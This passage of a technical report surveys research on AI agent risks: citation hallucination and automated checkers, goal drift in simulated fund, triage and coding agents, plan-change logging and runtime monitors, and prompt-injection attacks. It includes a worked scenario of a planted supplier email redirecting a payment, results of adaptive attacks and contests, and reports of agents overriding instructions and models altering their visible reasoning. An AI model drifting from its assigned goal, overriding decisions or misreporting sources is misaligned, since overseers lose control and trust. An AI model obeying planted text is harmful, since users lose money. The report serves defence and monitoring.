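| It raised its prices by 6% in January | Trade magazine | Partly, since the rise applied only to coated paper |
| It is the cheapest supplier in the region | None | No |

Two of the three citations fully support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. If partial support counted, precision would be 100% and recall 75%. The assistant could also reach 100% precision by deleting the magazine citation, but recall would stay at 50%. Measuring only precision would reward an agent for leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

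Studies define citation precision and recall differently. *DeepTRACE* (2025) replaces recall with "thoroughness", the share of all possible accurate citations that an answer includes. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate (57%), but the sources would have allowed ten accurate citations, so thoroughness is 40%. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient, because a source passes if it supports some key points of the statement. None of these measures can detect a correct citation to a source that the agent didn't use.

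### How often research agents cite badly

Early measurements showed that models cited sources poorly. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, as summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, but that Perplexity's agent cited more accurately.

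In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents. If a link failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Between 5% and 18% of links did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all links also had no archived copy, so those pages probably never existed. The archive misses some real pages, though, so a few of these may have gone offline.

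This fault is also fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links while they wrote. The share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The check was inconclusive for 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. A much smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

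A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130, fetched the pages the models cited and had another model check each claim. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The method was strict, in that it counted uncertain cases as failures and applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

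Longer searches made the results worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance barely changed. The number of sources in a report is therefore a poor sign of its accuracy. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources.

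In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where such errors arise in three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and write a joint report. Citation recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose with the main agent that assembled them, and about 31% of all its errors were hallucinations. Most of the others were citation faults, such as relying on uncited notes or dropping a citation.

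Only 4% of extracts from single documents contained errors, compared with 71% of sampled sentences in the notes that combined several documents. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the main agent the extracts instead of the notes. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is less certain because each recall figure has a standard error of about four points. Telling the agent not to use uncited information had a similar effect.

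Sometimes the right source is in the report but attached to the wrong sentence. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the attached citation supported only 30% to 46% of the claims that had support somewhere in the search results. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the rest, so moving the citation would fix these cases without changing the claim.

The most common fault in the better systems may now be making claims that the cited sources only partly support. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems, including several models from the second half of 2026. They use *smoothing* to mean drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited evidence allows. An agent might turn one experiment's result into a general rule, or combine separate findings into a claim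 that no source tested.

One search agent looked for evidence for each conclusion and another looked for evidence against it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with scores of 3 or more flagging a materially misleading claim. It flagged about a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags, but the large differences between systems are more convincing.

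One likely cause is that the models opened few of the pages they cited. In the logs, Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 model, opened only 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which often leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes helped much less.

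Logs are less helpful for deciding whether an agent relied on a source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

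Planting moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions based on other web pages. Training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce these rates. The models were small and received a fixed set of five passages, so the figures may not apply to large agents that search for themselves. Wallat and colleagues had earlier found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, using a larger model and a different counting method.

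In a risk register, citing a source the model didn't use is less urgent than making an unsupported claim, because a reader who follows the link will still find support. But it weakens the case for treating citations as part of the agent's reasoning. If the model answered from memory, its next answer may be out of date even when the cited page is current.

### How far to trust an automatic checker

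Most of these measurements use a model to classify whether a source supports a claim, and a company would need a similar checker to monitor its agent. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same agent outputs. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The three checkers they compared in detail mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another rated it as supported in 60% to 80% of cases.

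Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on human-labelled scientific claims. The last two columns below apply those results to a hypothetical 1,000 citations, 100 of them unsupported.

| Checker | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations caught | Caught out of 100 | False alarms out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 54 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 92 | 486 |
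| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 97 | 675 |

The lenient checker misses almost half of the unsupported citations, and the strict ones would overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms. Even the strict checkers flagged less than a fifth of citations in ordinary agent output, so the labelled claims were evidently harder. The checkers differ mainly in their cut-offs. When Goo and colleagues adjusted these so that all three caught the same share of unsupported citations, the checkers performed about equally well.

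*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with deliberate errors. The models' scores for judging whether the source supported the claim were too close to separate statistically, and the expensive models were not reliably better. Checkers can do fairly well in a narrow field. The legal checker in *GANDR* (2026) caught 87.5% of the assertions that law-trained annotators questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified.

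The checker gives each citation a support score from 0 to 1, and the company flags everything at or below a cut-off, which it chooses based on the share of unsupported citations it wants to catch. Goo and colleagues take *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90%, the cut-off is the score in position *k*, where *k* is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th score.

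With this setting, the checker flagged about 3% to 6% of cited sentences from two research systems, a manageable number to review. But the guarantee depends on the examples used to calibrate the cut-off, and Goo and colleagues used passages that were plainly unrelated to the claim. On harder cases, where the passage was on topic but did not support the claim, a cut-off meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught 37%. A company would need to calibrate the cut-off on labelled bad citations from its own agent and expect to review more sentences.

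### What the hallucination row should log

The log should contain enough detail for someone to repeat the check. *CompareDR* (2026) has useful labels for citations: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A page that fails to load counts as insufficient material, because the failure isn't evidence against the claim.

| What to check | What to log | When to stop or intervene |
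|---|---|---|
| Values in a payment or another action that is hard to reverse | The source record, and whether all the values match within it | Hold the action after one missing or mismatched value |
| Completeness of tool results | Errors, retries, rows returned and rows expected | Allow no total or payment until the counts agree |
| Cited pages | Whether the link works and whether the agent opened the page | Replace a dead link, and open the page before relying on a disputed or important claim |
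| Support for each claim | One of the five labels, with the checker's name and cut-off | Hold a contradicted claim, narrow a partly supported one, and send uncertain cases to a person |

The threshold should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an employee's check of a value costs $5 and paying the wrong invoice costs $1,000. Holding the payment is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.5%. Roughly a third of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could not certify had no traceable source, so a hold would make sense even with a much more reliable agent. In an internal draft where a wrong number costs $10 to correct, the same one-in-three chance gives an expected loss of about $3.30, which is less than the $5 check, so it would be cheaper to mark the number as unverified and carry on.

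When the software holds an action, the agent can have one chance to find the right record or report that it can't. After that, a person should decide, because an agent that keeps trying may eventually produce a wrong value that passes the check.

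## Goal drift: simulations of long tasks

A grounding check won't catch goal drift, because an agent can get every price and invoice number right while working toward the wrong goal. To measure drift, researchers need a task with a known goal and a way to quantify how much of the agent's behaviour serves it. They have mostly used simulations, which also let them vary the task's length and the pressure on the agent.

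### A fund manager under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) contains the first systematic measurements of goal drift in agents. In its simulation, a language model manages the portfolio of a fictional fund, Apex Capital. The model's instructions set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and growth forecasts, can look up each company's emissions, and buys and sells shares. The fast-growing companies have high emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals at once.

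The pressure comes from emails and news articles. If the goal is low emissions, a pension fund may complain that the policy has cost its retirees money. If the agent yields to this pressure, later articles praise its new direction. None of the messages contains an instruction to change the goal. Arike and colleagues noticed that appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

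Their main drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

drift = φ_b − φ_e (or 0, if φ_e is the larger)

φ_e = Σ α_e(t) ÷ Σ θ_e(t)

At step *t*, α_e(t) is the amount invested in shares that serve the assigned goal, and θ_e(t) is all the money available to invest, including the proceeds of sales. The symbol Σ adds up each amount over the steps, so φ_e is the fraction of the available money that went toward the goal. The subscript *e* marks the evaluation run under pressure, and *b* marks the baseline run. φ_b uses the same formula. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

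The drift score can't fall below zero, so random variation pushes the average up. If pressure had no effect, but half of the pairs of runs differed by 0.1 in one direction and half by 0.1 in the other, the average score would be 0.05 instead of 0. Very small scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

All four models drifted over 30 steps. When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The drift nearly disappeared when Arike and colleagues told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should spend its whole budget on that goal and completely ignore the other.

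However, the baseline runs all used the firmer wording, so the high scores under the plain wording may partly reflect a looser reading of the goal, not just the pressure. An agent told only to maximise profits might keep some money in reserve even if nobody emailed it.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund's assets reached $5 billion, then switch by itself to minimising emissions. Even with firm wording and no emails pressing it to continue, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, still bought the right shares after 64 steps.

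The agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones. Arike and colleagues scored this drift through inaction separately, as the fraction of the final portfolio invested in unsuitable companies minus the same fraction in the baseline.

To test whether length alone causes drift, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled that phase with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, forty steps of comparing prices would affect the purchasing assistant mainly by giving it forty examples to copy, and less by pushing the original request far back in the text.

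### Drift inherited from another model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps when pressured to abandon the profit goal.

They measured drift differently:

drift at step *t* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable shares − money in unsuitable shares) ÷ total money

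A portfolio entirely in suitable shares scores 0, one entirely in unsuitable shares scores 1, and an even split scores 0.5. The formula describes the portfolio at one moment, so an agent that strays for five quarters and then moves all its money back returns to 0. In the older score, those five quarters would still count. The new formula also has no baseline, so a portfolio with 60% in suitable shares and 40% in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.4, whereas the older method gave 0.2 in the example with an 80% baseline. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

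Menon and colleagues then let the much weaker GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 steps, and it drifted from its goal. They gave its record to each newer model, which continued for ten steps under the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further. When they reasoned in writing first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

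In a longer version in which the goal changed at step 32, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, the same failure that Arike and colleagues found. The pressured takeovers all continued a single GPT-4o mini run, so they show that a model can inherit drift but give little evidence of how often it would.

The results were milder in a simulated emergency room. The agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, but it also received messages about deaths and negligence that favored going by medical need. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, the largest number is four. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, two pairs are in the wrong order,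 so the drift is 0.5.

Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The test also shows that a drift score measures only departure from the assigned goal. Many people would prefer the agent that drifted and saw the sickest patients first, so when an agent drifts, the risk's owner should check the instruction as well as the agent.

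Short tests of obedience didn't predict these results well. Menon and colleagues gave the models operator instructions and a user message that contradicted those instructions. Qwen3-235B followed the operator more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. A company would learn more from a long simulation of its own task than from a short test.

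### Coding agents and the values they favour

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks. Three models each handled 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per condition. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about legal penalties.

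The agents broke the instruction more readily when the comments appealed to security or privacy. In one test, GPT-5 mini was instructed to save time by not repeating an identity check. By the ninth request, it was putting the check back in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini mostly obeyed the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy in response to comments that more personal data would improve the product.

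The agent overrode a decision without asking, though an engineer might be glad that it restored a security check. Anyone who can write a comment in the code could exploit this tendency to override decisions. The most forceful comments were phrased as orders, so these runs also resemble prompt injection. The choices were also somewhat artificial, because each request had only two possible outcomes.

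Detection methods matter for a register because a monitor that read only the agent's plans would have missed some violations. Software searched the finished code for violations, and a separate model looked for violations that the agent had openly planned. In some runs without pressure, the software found violations that the agent had never announced. Saebo and colleagues think these may have been mistakes rather than deliberate choices.

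### How to log a change of plan

In a simulation, the researchers know which actions serve the goal, but a company often doesn't, so it needs a signal it can find in the trajectory. The draft register's signal is "plan drift without rationale", a change of plan with no recorded reason.

The agent writes a plan at the start, and software stores it where the agent can't edit it, so that later changes can be checked. The stored plan contains the user's request word for word, any limits, the steps, and the conditions for moving from one step to the next. Every later change gets an entry with the old text, the new text and a pointer to the item in the trajectory that justifies the change. Software can reject an entry if the pointer is missing or leads to an item that doesn't exist or came after the change.

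An employee might ask the purchasing assistant to renew the usual order of 40 boxes from Northfield Paper and pay for it. The log could then contain these two changes:

| | Innocent change | Suspect change |
|---|---|---|
| When | Step 12 | Step 31 |
| Old plan | Order 40 boxes for Monday | Order from Northfield |
| New plan | Order 25 boxes for Monday and 15 for Thursday | Ask three suppliers for quotes and order from the cheapest |
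| Pointer | Step 11: Northfield has only 25 boxes until Thursday | Step 27: a web page lists another supplier's lower price |
| What changes | The steps | The goal |
| Response | Log it and continue | Hold the order and ask the employee |

Both changes point to a real observation, so a pointer alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The log also needs a rule that an observation can justify changing the steps, but only an instruction from the user or operator can justify changing the goal or the limits. The lower price is a good reason to tell the employee about the other supplier, but not to buy from that supplier.

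This rule would also have flagged GPT-4o mini in a run that Menon and colleagues quote. The agent noted which share had the highest expected growth, then bought a greener one because of criticism from stakeholders. The criticism was in the record, but the stakeholders had no authority to change the goal.

A person or program still has to decide whether a change affects the goal or only the steps. If the change is to a supplier, a payee or an amount, software can decide by comparing the new value with the request. If the employee had asked for "some decent paper", a person or another model would have to judge, and would sometimes get it wrong.

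A log of changes also misses drift through inaction. If a fund manager keeps its old shares after the goal has changed, there is no change of plan to record. The stored plan therefore needs conditions for when it should change, so that software can raise an alarm if, for example, the fund passes $5 billion and the plan stays the same.

An agent can also act against the plan without changing it, so software has to compare each tool call with the current plan and treat an email to an unlisted supplier, for example, as an unrecorded change. This kind of log is a proposal based on the failures in the simulations, so a company should measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary runs before letting it stop any work.

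### When the stated reason is missing or wrong

The log depends partly on what the agent writes about its own plans, and early evidence for trusting these statements was encouraging. At the end of the hardest fund simulations, Arike and colleagues asked each model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, gave a wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Asking an agent to state its goal therefore looked like an easy and useful check.

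It looks less useful for the newer models, several of which stated the right goal and still failed to follow it. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was its sole objective and described two poor shares as "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

An agent can also give an incomplete reason for its actions, or none at all. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are declining, and that visible reasoning is becoming less informative.

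OpenAI found something similar in its own model. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its visible reasoning in 60.9% of cases at one range of lengths, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a model can control what a reader sees, but OpenAI had asked it to do so, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary purchasing assistant would give a false reason. Some successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no visible reasoning.

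Written reasoning is still worth collecting. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better when it could read a stronger agent's reasoning, and that asking the agent follow-up questions helped further. A sensible rule for the register is to treat a missing reason as grounds for an alarm, but never to dismiss an alarm about the agent's actions because the agent gave a plausible reason.

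### Correcting an agent during the run

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested LivePlan, a system that corrects coding agents while they work. The agents fix faults in real software projects, and their instructions lay out a plan: find the fault, reproduce it, write a fix and test it.

LivePlan checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, to check for ten kinds of drift. If the agent is about to submit an untested fix or is stuck in a loop, LivePlan blocks the action and gives advice. If the agent has only spent more than seven steps in the same phase, LivePlan adds advice but lets it continue, because a hard fault may need a long search. A stronger model writes the advice at most once every five steps, and the advice covers only the next step. Between those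 calls, LivePlan uses standard messages.

The table shows the share of faults that the agents fixed in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Periodic advice did worse partly because it disrupted runs that were going well. Between 11 and 17 faults per model went from fixed to unfixed with periodic advice, compared with 2 to 7 with LivePlan. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the periodic advisor told it to keep searching.

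Another method, writing a whole new plan after a first attempt, lowered the success rate for two of the three models. Following one of these plans, the agent looked for code that did not exist. An advisor can also hallucinate, and is more likely to do so when it writes a detailed plan.

Some of LivePlan's improvement could be luck, since an agent may fix a fault on one attempt and fail on the next. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only faults that had the same outcome in two runs without a monitor. The gains shrank from 5–15 percentage points to 3–10, but remained positive for all three models. These smaller figures may understate the benefit, because the test leaves out the borderline faults where a little advice is most likely to matter.

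LivePlan's advisor intervened in 83% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. MiniMax-M2.5 fixed 58% of the faults and received advice in 83% of runs, so at least 71% of its successful runs included advice. Intervening this often is acceptable when the advice costs a few cents per run, but a person who received an alert each time would soon stop reading the alerts.

LivePlan's rules also mostly detect inefficient or careless work rather than a change of goal. If the purchasing assistant moved from renewing an order to negotiating with a cheaper supplier, it might not repeat or skip any steps, so the rules might miss the change. The trial is good evidence that simple checks against a plan can improve an agent's work, but only indirect evidence that they would prevent the wrong purchase.

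Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, came closer to studying goal drift. They define it as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, as when a search agent keeps researching the film after finding the actress it needs. They trained a second model to supervise the agent instead of writing rules.

After each new step, the supervisor makes a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether an intervention would affect the outcome. It reasons at length and writes guidance only if this estimate is high enough. To train it, Shen and colleagues took states from the middle of earlier runs, tried several interventions from each one, and compared the results with what happened when the agent continued without intervention.

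Without intervention, the agent averaged 42.7 out of 100 on seven sets of questions. An untrained supervisor raised the average by 1.8 points, and a trained one raised it by 6.7 while intervening slightly less than once per question. The trained supervisor also did better than the same model trained to plan the work in advance or check it afterwards.

In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points. A company that asks another model to supervise its agents without training it could therefore make them perform worse.

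Shen and colleagues measured answer quality rather than drift. In the main experiment, the supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent, so some of its guidance may have helped with the question itself rather than with drift. This difference in strength can't explain the whole gain, because the same supervisor model was much less helpful before training.

### Explicit goals, checkpoints and clean handovers

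The easiest mitigation is to state the goal and its limits more fully. Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the fund manager's budget included money it had already invested. This largely eliminated GPT-5 mini's remaining drift but made little difference to most of the other models.

In simulated cybersecurity work, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside target in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express reports that this behaviour became much less common when AISI's researchers told the model that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

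The purchasing assistant's instructions could name the supplier, the quantity and the maximum price, and require the assistant to ask before contacting anyone else. This is safer than copying the firm wording from the fund simulation, which worked by telling the agent to ignore everything except one goal. A company that wants its paper order renewed probably has other concerns too, such as whether the price has doubled.

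Checkpoints are most useful at the end of a phase, when agents tend to carry on with the old goal, and before an action that is hard to reverse. At these points, software can compare the pending order with the stored request. If they don't match, it can use the recovery method from *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), which goes back through the trajectory until it finds a run of steps that still fit the goal. For the purchasing assistant, this would be somewhere before step 31. Going back restores the plan but can't recall emails the assistant has already sent to other suppliers.

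Handovers between models need particular care because of inherited drift. A company might let a cheap model start a task and bring in a stronger one when the first struggles, which is when the record is most likely to contain drift. Agents already summarise their records when these grow too long. Replacing the record with a summary removes many of the bad examples, but summaries often leave out limits the user set.

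*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 unusual requirements scattered through a long conversation about a project. Three rounds of summarising removed 53% of the requirements, and the model fell back on ordinary defaults without warning.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. For example, a summary would probably keep "renew the paper order" but might drop "don't contact other suppliers". The paper also found that summarising barely changed benchmark scores for models that can read very long records, so an agent could lose the limits a company set without the company seeing its success rate fall.

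*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that agents working from a summary were more likely to keep acting after the task was complete. An assistant that can pay invoices could then pay the same one twice.

The new model should therefore receive the original request and its limits word for word, outside any summary. *RECAP* (2026) uses a version of this method, in which the agent keeps the original task and receives a summary of progress, decisions and remaining work. The purchasing assistant should also get the current orders and payments directly from the company's systems, along with the log of approved changes. It doesn't need the previous model's running commentary, which could pass on the drift.

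The new model also has to deal with what the old one left behind, such as the unsuitable shares in the fund simulation. If the old model left a half-finished order with a cheaper supplier, the handover should include an instruction to check that order against the original request and ask the employee whether to cancel it.

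## Prompt injection: attack tests and system designs

Goal drift can happen without an attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone plants text to steer the agent towards a goal they have chosen. This makes the risk harder to measure, because an attacker whose text is blocked can change it and try again. A test that doesn't include these revised attacks can make a defence seem more effective than it is.

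### How a web page can act as a command

The agent's loop puts instructions, requests and tool results into one long text, so an email or web page reaches the model through the same channel as a command. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and it sometimes fails. Databases had a similar weakness, in which text a customer typed into a form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no such separation.

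The false Northfield email about a new bank account only has to appear in the purchasing assistant's search results to redirect a payment. When the assistant searches the mailbox for the March invoice, it finds the attacker's email along with the genuine invoice. The model writes a payment call with the right supplier, invoice number and amount, but with the attacker's account. The assistant then reports that it has paid the March invoice.

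The report looks normal, so the employee has no reason to investigate. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The user may not have to open the email, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot showed in 2025.

The attacker could also leave out the request and state only that Northfield has changed banks. The email would then contain no command to detect. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which fools people too.

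### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and contests

Early tests used fixed sets of attacks. The best known is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. Task completion is measured because an agent could avoid every attack sent by email by refusing to read email, but it would then fail tasks that depend on email.

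A fixed set of test attacks becomes less informative as models improve against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to suit each of 12 published defences. The attack success rates reported in the original evaluations were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

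Anthropic's coding test shows the same effect on a single model. The test uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, and it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. One version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% against the same model in the same scenarios.

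Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because Shade practises on the same scenarios it is scored on. Real attackers seldom know a company's exact instructions and tools, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. The 90.93% is therefore a poor estimate of what a company would experience. It is still good evidence that the 2.68% depended as much on the attacker as on the model.

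*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker could practise on one company's model and then use the same strategy on another's.

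Contest results depend heavily on who takes part. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for attacks on agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the company's November contest broke any model. That figure isn't specific to prompt injection, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model.

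Gray Swan builds a benchmark from the best contest attacks, choosing those that work against many models. Each version of the benchmark is fixed while in use, but Gray Swan updates it with attacks from new contests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5. In Anthropic's September results, the rate was 4.8%. By then the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started running it with its cybersecurity and biology filters on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

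### Success rates in late 2026

The newest independent results come from the tracker Gray Swan launched on December 1. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the main figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from another security company, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the permitted number of attempts.

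| Source and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0%; Claude Opus 5: 4.8% |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%; Grok 4.5: 91.4% |
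| Anthropic, coding against the newer Shade | 200 | Claude Fable 5.1: 95% of scenarios |

These attacks rarely succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon but nearly always succeeded against Nemotron, an open-weight model, so a company that switched from the first to the second would be far more exposed. The register should therefore name the model version each rating applies to, and somebody should review the rating when the model changes.

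Small differences between the leading models mean much less. PromptArmor's figure for Gemini 4 Carbon has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost zero or nearly twice the one reported. The tests also give different results. iAfrica reports rates for Anthropic's models close behind Gemini's 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, yet 10.0% of PromptArmor's attacks on Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded within five. Fewer attempts should give a lower rate, so the difference must come from the attacks, the tasks or the settings.

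The testers have commercial interests as well. PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest success rates against leading models, which gives it a reason to favour attacks that work. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI developers, although it states that it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026).

Attack success also depends on the kind of access an agent has. In Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The developer of the purchasing assistant therefore has another reason to have it reach the supplier database through a tool, if possible, instead of clicking through the database's website.

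### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

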